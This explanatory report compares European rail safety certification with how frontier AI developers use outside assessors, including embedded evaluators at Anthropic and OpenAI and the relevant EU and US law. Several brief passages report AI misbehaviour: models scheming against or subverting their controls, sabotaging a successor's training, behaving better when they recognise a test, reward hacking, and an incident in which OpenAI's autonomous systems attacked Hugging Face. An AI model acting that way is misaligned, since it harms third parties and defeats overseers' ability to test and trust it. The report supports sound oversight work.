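# Independent Assessors for Frontier AI and the Experience of Rail Certification

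## What is an independent assessor, and who checks whom on the railway?

An independent assessor is a person or body, separate from those who build or run a system, that judges whether the system is acceptably safe or meets set requirements. Railways have long relied on such assessors to judge new trains and signalling, and the European Union has detailed rules on who may do this work. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began to allow outside assessors more recently and have far fewer rules to guide them.

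The company that builds a system knows most about it and also gains most from its approval, so someone else needs to judge it. Even honest engineers can miss a weakness, because they share the assumptions behind the design and have a delivery date to meet. Passengers cannot inspect signalling software, and in practice most train companies and ministries cannot either. They depend on an assessor who understands the system well enough to find fault with it and has no stake in its sale. On European railways, the company under assessment usually chooses the assessor, which makes independence harder to secure.

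The assessor's job is easy to confuse with those of other people who look for faults. The builder's own testers work inside the project and answer to its managers. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, therefore lists independent safety assessment separately from the project's own verification and validation in *EN 50129* (2026), its standard for signalling electronics. In the November 2024 draft, it defines independence of roles as "freedom from involvement in the same intellectual, commercial or management entity". A regulator has the legal power to permit or forbid, whereas an assessor delivers a judgement that others use. An assessor also has to imagine an accident before it happens, while an accident investigator looks for causes after something has gone wrong.

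### Safety cases and safety integrity levels

In signalling, the assessor mostly studies a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For an automatic level crossing, for example, the railway claims that the barriers are always down before a train reaches the road. Its engineers show that a sensor 1,000 metres up the line detects every train, that the crossing needs 20 seconds to warn drivers and close, and that a train at the line's top speed of 140 kilometres an hour takes about 26 seconds to cover the distance. They support each step with test records and calculations. If the railway later raises the speed limit to 200 kilometres an hour without changing the crossing, the argument fails because the warning time falls to 18 seconds.

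A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be, with 4 the strictest. A function that stops two trains from receiving permission to enter the same stretch of track would normally carry SIL 4, because its failure could cause a collision. A function that warns maintenance staff of an overheating equipment cabinet might need only SIL 1. CENELEC uses the term "basic integrity" for functions below SIL 1, whose tolerable failure rate is once in 100,000 hours (about eleven years) or more often.

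Testing cannot confirm that a system meets the strictest targets. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets a design target of at most one failure in a billion operating hours, or roughly 114,000 years, for failures that could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths. Nobody can run a trial for that long. The regulation therefore also requires safety and quality processes strict enough to control mistakes in design and manufacture, and an assessor has to judge those processes as well as the numbers.

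### ISA, AsBo and NoBo

European railways use several assessors, with different legal footings and different tasks.

The independent safety assessor (ISA) comes from the CENELEC standards for railway signalling and software. According to Railway News' *The Guardian of Technical Safety*, an ISA examines the developer's safety case and checks that hardware and software reach the safety integrity level (SIL) the developer claims. Jovicic's *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body*, written for the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), points out that EU railway law does not establish the role, so an ISA normally enters a project through a contract or a national rule. It adds that the standards do not require the ISA to prove its competence to any authority.

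A party that wants to make a change to the railway, called the proposer, must show that the change is safe. If the change is important enough for safety to count as "significant", an assessment body (AsBo) checks the proposer's risk assessment under Regulation 402/2013. The change may concern signalling, trains or the way a company organises its operations. The AsBo must normally hold accreditation, a formal finding by a national accreditation body that it is competent and impartial for that kind of work, or an equivalent called recognition. It may be a department of the proposer's own company, provided that it had no part in designing, running or assessing the risks of the system in question.

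The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/797* (2016) sets out the role of the notified body (NoBo). A member state names it to certify that a product meets the EU's technical specifications for interoperability. Jovicic describes the NoBo's work as "standard based checks" and the AsBo's as a professional judgement on whether the system will fulfil its safety requirements. For example, a NoBo might find that a new train-control unit meets every clause of the specification, while an AsBo might find that nobody has considered how the unit behaves next to a forty-year-old track detector.

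One firm can hold all these roles. The certification company DNV is accredited to one international standard as a NoBo and to another as an AsBo and ISA, according to its *Accredited railway assessment & certification*. A proposer can also avoid paying twice by giving the ISA's work to an AsBo with the right competence. The sector does not agree on how thorough an AsBo's assessment should be. ERA's *Recommendation for Use 01* reports that some stakeholders, and some AsBos, see the role as a rather superficial check that the proposer followed the steps, and expect an ISA to do the deeper technical work. On that view, an ISA often does the most demanding part of the assessment, although EU law does not require anyone to appoint one.

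### The chain of checks

A proposer or manufacturer shows that its system is safe, and an AsBo or NoBo checks the evidence. An authorising body, which is a public authority, then decides whether the train or system may enter service. A national accreditation body checks the assessor, and accreditation bodies from other countries check the accreditation body.

The proposer remains responsible for safety throughout. Under the European Commission's regulation, the proposer decides whether its change is significant, appoints the AsBo and determines what to do with the AsBo's conclusions. The AsBo has no veto, because the proposer may reject some of its conclusions if it justifies and documents the disagreement. The proposer must then sign a declaration that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level.

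The AsBo's report has influence because the proposer's declaration rests on it. When the change needs an authorisation, the national safety authority has to accept that declaration and may not ask for further checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. A NoBo that relies on such a declaration has more discretion and can refuse it if it justifies and documents its doubts. These provisions spare the proposer repeated examinations, but they also let a careless AsBo report get far through the process before anyone is entitled to reopen it, so a great deal depends on the quality of the AsBo.

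The accreditation body is responsible for ensuring that quality. SIQ, a Slovenian firm that assesses signalling, trains and energy supply, is accredited by Slovenia's national accreditation body, according to the firm's *Railway Systems and Interoperability*. After accrediting an assessor, such a body continues to monitor it and can narrow, suspend or withdraw the accreditation. An authority or NoBo that discovers poor work by an AsBo can report it to the accreditation body. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another through an association called European co-operation for Accreditation. Where a country uses recognition instead of accreditation, ERA organises the equivalent peer evaluations, according to Jovicic.

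### One signalling upgrade, step by step

Suppose an infrastructure manager, the company in charge of a national network's tracks, wants to replace the coloured lights on a 60-kilometre line with the European Train Control System (ETCS), which uses a screen in the cab to show each driver's permission to proceed. Before it invites bids, the manager must send its plans to ERA. The agency checks that the technical solution complies with the EU specifications and has two months after receiving the complete file to approve it or point out deficiencies.

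The manager, now a proposer, next decides whether the change is significant. Regulation 402/2013 gives it six criteria: the worst credible consequence of failure, novelty, complexity, how well it can monitor the change afterwards, how easily it can reverse the change, and whether earlier small changes have added up. Here a failure could send two trains towards each other, the technology is new to the staff, and nobody can put the old signals back overnight, so the manager decides that the change is significant. If it had decided otherwise, no AsBo could have overruled it, because the AsBo does not assess that decision. But the manager would have had to keep a written justification, which the national safety authority could examine in its ordinary supervision.

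The manager appoints an AsBo before the design is fixed. For ETCS the choice is narrower than usual, because under the 2019 signalling rules, quoted in ERA's *Annex 10 to guide for the application of the CCS TSI* (2022), the AsBo must be accredited or recognised in both signalling and "system safe integration". The same rules give that AsBo, instead of an ISA, the assessment that the CENELEC standards require. The latest version of the rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026), extends assessment under Regulation 402/2013 to all signalling subsystems, including those that the technical specification does not cover.

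The manufacturer that wins the contract writes the safety case for its equipment, and the manager keeps a hazard record for the whole change. One entry might cover the risk that a signaller enters the wrong kilometre for a temporary speed limit at a work site, so that trains pass the workers at full speed. The manufacturer agrees to add a cross-check to the software, and the train companies agree to brief their drivers. The manager can transfer the hazard to them only once they have evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution.

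Much of the danger arises where new equipment connects to old. A diagram in ERA's *Safe integration of the ETCS into the infrastructure* (2017) shows ETCS as part of the same railway system as point machines, track detectors and tunnel fire detection. The AsBo examines the riskiest areas in depth and samples the rest. It asks for evidence that the old track detectors work with the new equipment. The manager has none and orders tests. When the results satisfy the AsBo, it closes the issue and delivers its report, and the manager signs the declaration on hazards.

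Over the same months, a NoBo follows the project from design to final acceptance and checks the installation, including its interfaces, against the EU specifications. A designated body does the same for any national rules that apply. Based on their certificates, the manager also signs the "EC" declaration of verification, stating on its sole responsibility that the subsystem satisfies the law.

The boundary between AsBo and NoBo frustrates some people who work with it. In a consultation on the signalling rules published by ERA (2022), one commenter complained that the draft would either have safety checked twice or complicate the interface between the two bodies. The commenter wanted the NoBo to take over the safety check for the parts under EU specifications. ERA did not adopt the suggestion, replying that the rules had to keep the requirements separate.

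Finally, the manager sends its file to the national safety authority, with the declarations, proof of technical compatibility and safe integration, and ERA's earlier approval. The authority has one month to tell the manager whether the file is complete, and must decide within four months of receiving everything. It checks that the file is complete, relevant and consistent, which is much less work than repeating the engineering analysis. If it refuses, it must give reasons, and the manager can ask for a review and then appeal. The trains that will use the line need separate authorisations.

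### How Europe arrived at this arrangement

For much of the twentieth century, a single national company in most European countries ran the trains, maintained the track and approved its own equipment, so the engineers who judged a new signal often worked for the same organisation as those who had ordered it. Jovicic recounts that until about 2000 each state developed its own safety rules and standards, and that cross-border trains depended on voluntary agreements between countries and often had to go through unnecessary extra checks.

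The EU wanted an open railway market, so its legislation divided the old company's work among train operators, infrastructure managers, manufacturers, private assessors and public authorities. This left an authority in one country with little reason to accept the risk assessment of a manufacturer in another. The Railway Safety Directive of 2004 called for a common method of assessing risk, and the European Railway Agency, as ERA was then called, recommended one on 6 December 2007. The European Commission adopted it on 24 April 2009 as Regulation 352/2009.

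That regulation introduced the AsBo. It required independence, competence and integrity, but it contained no detailed requirements and no procedure for checking whether an AsBo met them. Europe therefore had official assessors for several years before it had a common way of checking them. Regulation 402/2013 provided one by adding accreditation and recognition. The Commission adopted it on 30 April 2013, and it replaced the earlier regulation on 21 May 2015.

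The reform served trade as much as safety. An AsBo's report is now valid across the EU. If another railway adopts the same system under the same conditions and with equivalent criteria for acceptable risk, a second AsBo may not question the report. Few authorities would have had grounds to accept such a strong rule without a common test of competence.

Directive 2016/797 of 11 May 2016 established the current division of authorising powers. According to the European Parliament's summary, ERA now authorises vehicles that run in several countries, while applicants may choose between ERA and the national authority for a vehicle that stays in one country. National authorities kept the power to authorise tracks and trackside signalling. Under the directive's preamble, ERA and the national authorities should take full responsibility for the authorisations they issue. The arrangement is still changing.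 *CSM Review vision document* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025) was written at ERA to prepare for a review of the common safety methods, including Regulation 402/2013.

The railway's experience is relevant to three questions about independent assessors for frontier AI: who vouches for the assessor, what keeps it independent of the company that hires it, and what it owes, and to whom, if its judgement is wrong.

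## Who assesses frontier AI developers today, and on what terms?

At the end of 2026, most outside assessment of frontier AI developers takes place under private contracts. A developer picks an assessor, and the two agree on what the assessor may see and publish. The newest contracts provide for embedded assessors, whose staff get access inside the company similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced such arrangements, although the assessors at OpenAI can see much less.

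### METR at Anthropic

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, could now use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. Anthropic itself chose METR, which had reviewed several of its risk reports over the previous year.

The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to Anthropic's internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment team. They can watch how a model develops during training and how the safeguards operate, whereas earlier assessors mostly tested a finished model from outside. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against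 its developer's intentions.

Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It reasons that a leak about architecture could do a lot of harm, because METR also works with other companies, and that architectural details seldom matter to a risk assessment. When they do, Anthropic can share them after explicit internal approval. The six also work apart from the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

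METR may publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information that falls into categories defined in advance, and Anthropic makes the final decision about what falls into them. If METR concluded that a safeguard failed during a particular training run, for example, Anthropic could not stop it from publishing that conclusion, but could make it remove the confidential details that explain the failure. METR could still state what access and information it had received.

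Funding is less settled. Anthropic wants a pooled fund or a government to pay for embedded assessment in the long run, but neither source exists yet. In the meantime, it is discussing trials with METR and other nonprofits, with the assessors using their own funds. Anthropic describes the arrangement as voluntary, and 春夏冬's account of the terms includes no notice period or other limit on the company's freedom to end it.

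The October terms are so new that METR's published work on Anthropic mostly reflects earlier conditions. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, made one employee available for an interview and let METR use the model for ten business days. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR signed off on the result, so outside readers cannot tell which sentences came from Anthropic.

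METR went further in a review published on 20 October, which examined the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove any part of it, and according to 春夏冬 it did neither. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities and gave little credit to the safeguards. It also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. METR had read a private version of the report with examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring systems responded. These examples led it to judge the monitoring weaker than the public version implied, a judgement nobody could have reached from public documents.

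An assessor can have deep access to a developer and still leave the public with little evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It estimated, with high uncertainty, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

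For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the October terms. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up its competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It stated its overall conclusions freely. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Because readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, METR's competence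 and independence matter more.

Most of Anthropic's other assessors work under tighter limits. Anthropic sorts assessors into three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what information a narrow investigation needs, and the assessor can publish only with Anthropic's approval. Assessors in the middle tier see more, can publish without approval, and may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified. METR is in the top tier, where assessors have the same publication rights as the middle tier, plus employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report while Anthropic still had a right of veto. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months.

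The consulting firm Accenture is also to evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards, and Anthropic pays for that work directly. Anthropic's own definition of independence excludes assessors who hold its shares or depend on it financially. Railways have much longer experience with the question of whether a paid assessor can meet such a test. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for proposing how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding.

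### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. OpenAI agreed a separate scope with each. Its protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for people who change employer, and delays before publication.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the clearest set of terms. Under those in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. They will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. They may use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working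 text that a model produces before it answers. They will also see safety case documents and transcripts of earlier training and test runs.

Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member after checking for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides on requests for further access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The published terms set the pilot's length but do not state whether either side may end it early.

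OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so if it finds that one of them deceives its supervisors, the public will not learn of it from the report. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there too. Transluce can therefore bypass the managers whose work it is assessing, but only by going to a body within OpenAI's own governance.

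Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls placed on them. OpenAI has set out four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. This resembles a rail assessor's work on a safety case in form, because the developer makes specific claims and someone else looks for flaws in them.

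Under an unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (Apollo's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was down for a weekend, Apollo could report this only if it found the gap in the logs or OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose this and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. OpenAI may also request the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

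METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and it sets its own priorities within that run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire is an assessor only in a loose sense. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An engineer who helped debug a railway signalling system would be part of the project and could not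 serve as its independent assessor.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce said in its announcement that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), noting that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could deter the employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards for embedded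 assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### What developers want from outside assessment

Outside testing predates these pilots. OpenAI has given independent testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had worked with the UK and US government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs on testing its o3 model. They received early versions of o3 and the final release candidates.

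OpenAI described its outside assessors' work as an additional layer of validation. The Frontier Model Forum took a similar view in its 2025 report on third-party assessment. It treated outside assessments as a supplement to a developer's own, useful for checking internal results and bringing in expertise the developer lacks. The Forum is funded by its member developers, so its account is best read as a description of what the industry wants from assessors. A rail AsBo has a further function, because its report supports a declaration that other companies and authorities must normally accept.

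Assessors themselves now consider tests of a finished model insufficient and too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. First, some severe risks arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a model might sabotage the training of its successor. Second, safety depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

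Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cause arose early in development, so in Apollo's view no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo hopes to work as an embedded assessor, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its argument about timing is still strong, and railway practice supports it, since a proposer should appoint its AsBo while findings can still change the design.

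METR tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. This is a rare case of one assessor applying a common process to several competitors.

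A political agreement has since added some pressure. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord calls for four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. It creates no new legal requirements, so for now a company that went without the external assessor would lose little beyond some of its reputation. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing it as only "a start". The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

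### The UK's state assessor

Unlike all these assessors, the UK AI Security Institute is a government body, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. Taxpayers fund it, so its budget does not depend on whether a developer likes its findings. It can also draw on classified knowledge, which helps it judge, for example, whether a model's advice on a weapon is accurate.

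Its access nevertheless depends on agreements with the developers. The institute has no statutory power to demand a model or stop a release, and it has described its work as a secondary check that does not certify systems as safe. It is a public body, like a national safety authority in rail, but a developer may decline to cooperate with it, which is odd by railway standards. A government can also have interests of its own, such as attracting AI companies to the country, which public funding does not remove.

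### What the law requires

The EU has the most developed law on frontier models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The company that provides such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but the company may carry out the evaluations itself.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring developers to use outside assessors. The Commission published it in July 2025, and companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. That chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant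 risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and the developer must give them enough access and time.

A developer needs no outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is at least as safe in that respect as one that has already gone through the full process. It may also do without one if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

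Both exceptions have a sensible purpose, since developers release models frequently and few organisations can test them well. But the developer first judges whether an exception applies, much as a railway proposer decides whether its own change is significant. The developer also decides whether an evaluator is qualified, whereas on a railway an accreditation body does this. It has to explain these choices to the Commission's AI Office, so a weak justification carries some risk.

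The Commission gained powers to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the developer's documents leave compliance unclear or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No private assessor has powers this strong, but the Commission uses them case by case, and a developer does not need its permission to release a model.

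The AI Act also has notified bodies, as the railway does, but only for certain high-risk AI systems. These are chiefly some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. If a hospital supplier builds a frontier model into a diagnostic device, a notified body may have to assess the device. The underlying model needs no such assessment, because the Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter with no certification step.

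In the United States, the main state laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its fullest requirements on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to hire any. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required annual outside audits from 2026.

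Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to bring it closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not require them to commission an outside audit.

Some lawmakers have proposed that the state license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify AI developers. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, is an early example. Certification would have been voluntary, and in the original version it would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year. None of the arrangements at Anthropic or OpenAI depends on such a licence.

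### The missing links

Parts of the rail certification process have rough counterparts in AI. Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's safety cases serve some of the same purposes as a proposer's evidence, and METR or Apollo examines them somewhat as an AsBo would. But an assessor can start work without an accreditation body confirming its competence, and a developer can release a model without an authority considering the assessor's report.

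The lack of a common check on assessors' competence already causes problems. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, argued at a conference in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they are reviewing, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Two assessors could disagree about the same model because one tested it with better supporting software. Several groups have proposed standards for assessors, and Transluce plans to document its working conditions against one of them, but a developer can still hire an assessor that follows none.

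The table compares the arrangements with the railway's treatment of a significant change that needs authorisation.

| Arrangement | Duty to use an outside assessor | Check on the assessor | Permission before release or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| European railway | Yes, by law | Accreditation or recognition, with peer evaluation | Authorising body decides |
| METR at Anthropic | Contract only | Missing: Anthropic applies its own criteria | Missing: Anthropic decides |
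| Four assessors at OpenAI | Contracts only | Missing: OpenAI selects the assessors | Missing: OpenAI decides |
| UK AI Security Institute | Missing: developers cooperate voluntarily | Government oversight, no accreditation | Missing: the institute cannot block a release |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Developer applies the Code's criteria and explains its choice | Missing |
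| Commission's powers under the AI Act | Commission may evaluate case by case | Commission appoints any outside experts | Missing, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Missing: the laws rely on disclosure | Missing | Missing |
| California's SB 813 (not passed in 2025) | Missing: certification would have been voluntary | State licence | Missing |

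## How does a rail assessor reach a judgement?

An AsBo works in four steps, which Jovicic sets out in guidance for the EU's rail agency. It first learns what the proposer wants to change and who is managing the work, then plans its assessment around the risks it considers most serious. Next, it examines evidence and follows up the faults it finds. Finally, it writes a report. The European Commission's Regulation 402/2013 lists what the AsBo must assess but does not prescribe a working method.

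The proposer carries out the risk assessment, and the AsBo judges whether the proposer did it properly and whether the results justify confidence in the system.

### Understanding the change

In the earlier example, an infrastructure manager is replacing lineside signals with ETCS on a 60-kilometre line. The AsBo first asks for a definition of the new system that covers its purpose, functions and boundaries, the other systems it connects to, the existing safety measures and the assumptions behind the risk assessment. The AsBo also needs the manager's plans for safety and quality, a description of each company's role, and evidence that the people doing the risk assessment are competent.

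The AsBo studies the organisation because it cannot check every calculation. If one engineer is doing safety work that needs four, the AsBo has reason to doubt even the results it does not check in detail. For signalling, it also checks that the project's organisation suits the required SIL, including how separate the software's testers are from its developers. If another body has already certified the manager's safety and quality processes, the AsBo does not assess them again, but it still checks that the project follows them.

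Jovicic recommends that the AsBo start before the risk assessment produces its first results. The manager can then correct a poor method for finding hazards before basing months of analysis on it. An AsBo that joins late should first identify the outstanding problems and report them to the proposer.

### Planning around the assessor's own view of risk

The AsBo ranks the risks itself, regardless of the proposer's ranking. It examines most closely any weaknesses in the project's organisation, mistakes in applying the risk-management process, and anything that could lead to a collision, a derailment or another familiar kind of rail accident. It decides how closely to examine the rest.

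The AsBo cannot simply adopt the proposer's ranking of hazards, because that ranking may be wrong. Under the regulation, a proposer need not analyse a hazard further once its experts class the risk as "broadly acceptable", meaning so small that further safety measures would be unreasonable. The proposer only has to record the hazard and justify the classification, so one mistake can leave a serious hazard without further analysis. For example, the infrastructure manager might treat a wrongly entered temporary speed limit as a minor risk because signallers seldom make that error. The AsBo might rank it near the top because a single error could kill people working on the track.

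The AsBo need not tell the proposer its detailed strategy. If the proposer knew that the AsBo would concentrate on speed limits, it could put its best engineers on that part and neglect the others. The two sides still agree on practical arrangements, and the final report summarises the plan and describes what the AsBo assessed. An authority or another assessor can ask to see the full plan, but the proposer must give permission.

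*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar freedom for AI auditors, who would define their own measures and criteria and protect those criteria against gaming. METR (2025) had much less freedom in an earlier review for OpenAI. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as a malicious user might make it, and asked METR to review the method. OpenAI would consider only recommendations about drawing out dangerous abilities or adding tests, and only if it could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

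### Sampling and the vertical slice

An AsBo may examine a sample of the proposer's work, provided that the sample gives it confidence in the system. For the most serious risks it uses a "vertical slice", which means following a hazard through every stage, from its identification to the proof that the proposer has controlled it. For the wrongly entered speed limit, the AsBo might proceed as follows:

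1. It asks how the manager found the hazard. If a signaller happened to mention it over lunch, the manager's method may have missed similar hazards.
2. It checks how the manager classified the risk and why.
3. It examines how the manager decided what would make the risk acceptable. The manager can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk directly. If it compares the line with an older one, the AsBo checks that signallers there enter speed limits in the same way.
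4. It looks for the resulting safety requirements and for written agreement from whoever must fulfil them. Here the requirements are the manufacturer's software cross-check and the train companies' briefing for drivers.
5. It reads the test records. They show that the cross-check works on the signaller's main terminal, but nobody has tested it on the backup terminal.

The AsBo now has a reason to ask what else nobody tested on the backup terminal. A slice can help it find a weakness in how the whole project plans its tests. It would probably miss that weakness if it read every hazard description but no test records. The AsBo also checks the full hazard record to confirm that each hazard has an owner with the power to control it.

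The regulation sets no minimum sample size. Jovicic leaves the size to the assessor's judgement, based on factors such as the system's complexity and novelty and the proposer's safety culture. Two competent AsBos could therefore examine different hazards and find different faults. Sampling the hazard record cannot reveal unrecorded hazards, so the AsBo must pay particular attention to how the proposer searches for hazards. Faults can also lie outside the agreed scope of the assessment, as with the loss of temporary speed limits on the Cambrian line in Wales.

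### Reporting faults without solving them

The AsBo compares the proposer's plans with what people do in practice. It reads documents, interviews staff, observes work and checks qualifications. When it finds a serious fault, it tells the proposer promptly, by telephone if necessary, and confirms the finding in writing. It logs each finding with a priority and tracks it until the proposer resolves it or the final report lists it as an open issue. With the proposer's permission, an authority can consult the log to see how the proposer dealt with each problem.

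Some AI reviewers have had comparable evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. Anthropic also shared its stress-testing team's draft review, which could show METR where people inside the company had doubts.

An AsBo may explain what is wrong, but may not tell the proposer how to fix it. It can report that nobody has tested the backup terminal, but it cannot recommend removing the terminal or installing a particular program. If the manager followed such a recommendation, the AsBo would have to assess its own idea and would have a reason to approve it. The AsBo may give general advice that it could give to any similar project, such as what a standard means or what good practice is in safety management. The regulation also forbids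 the AsBo from imposing any of the three ways of deciding that a risk is acceptable.

Under the ban, an experienced assessor may see an obvious remedy but have to wait while the proposer tries two worse ones. The problem would be worse in AI, where few people know how to run the most difficult tests. METR made 17 recommendations to OpenAI, including one to train the modified model on data closer to ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in biology protocols. OpenAI added such data, and METR then judged that OpenAI had implemented the recommendation. A rail assessor would have trouble defending both giving the advice and judging whether it was followed, even though the advice probably improved the test.

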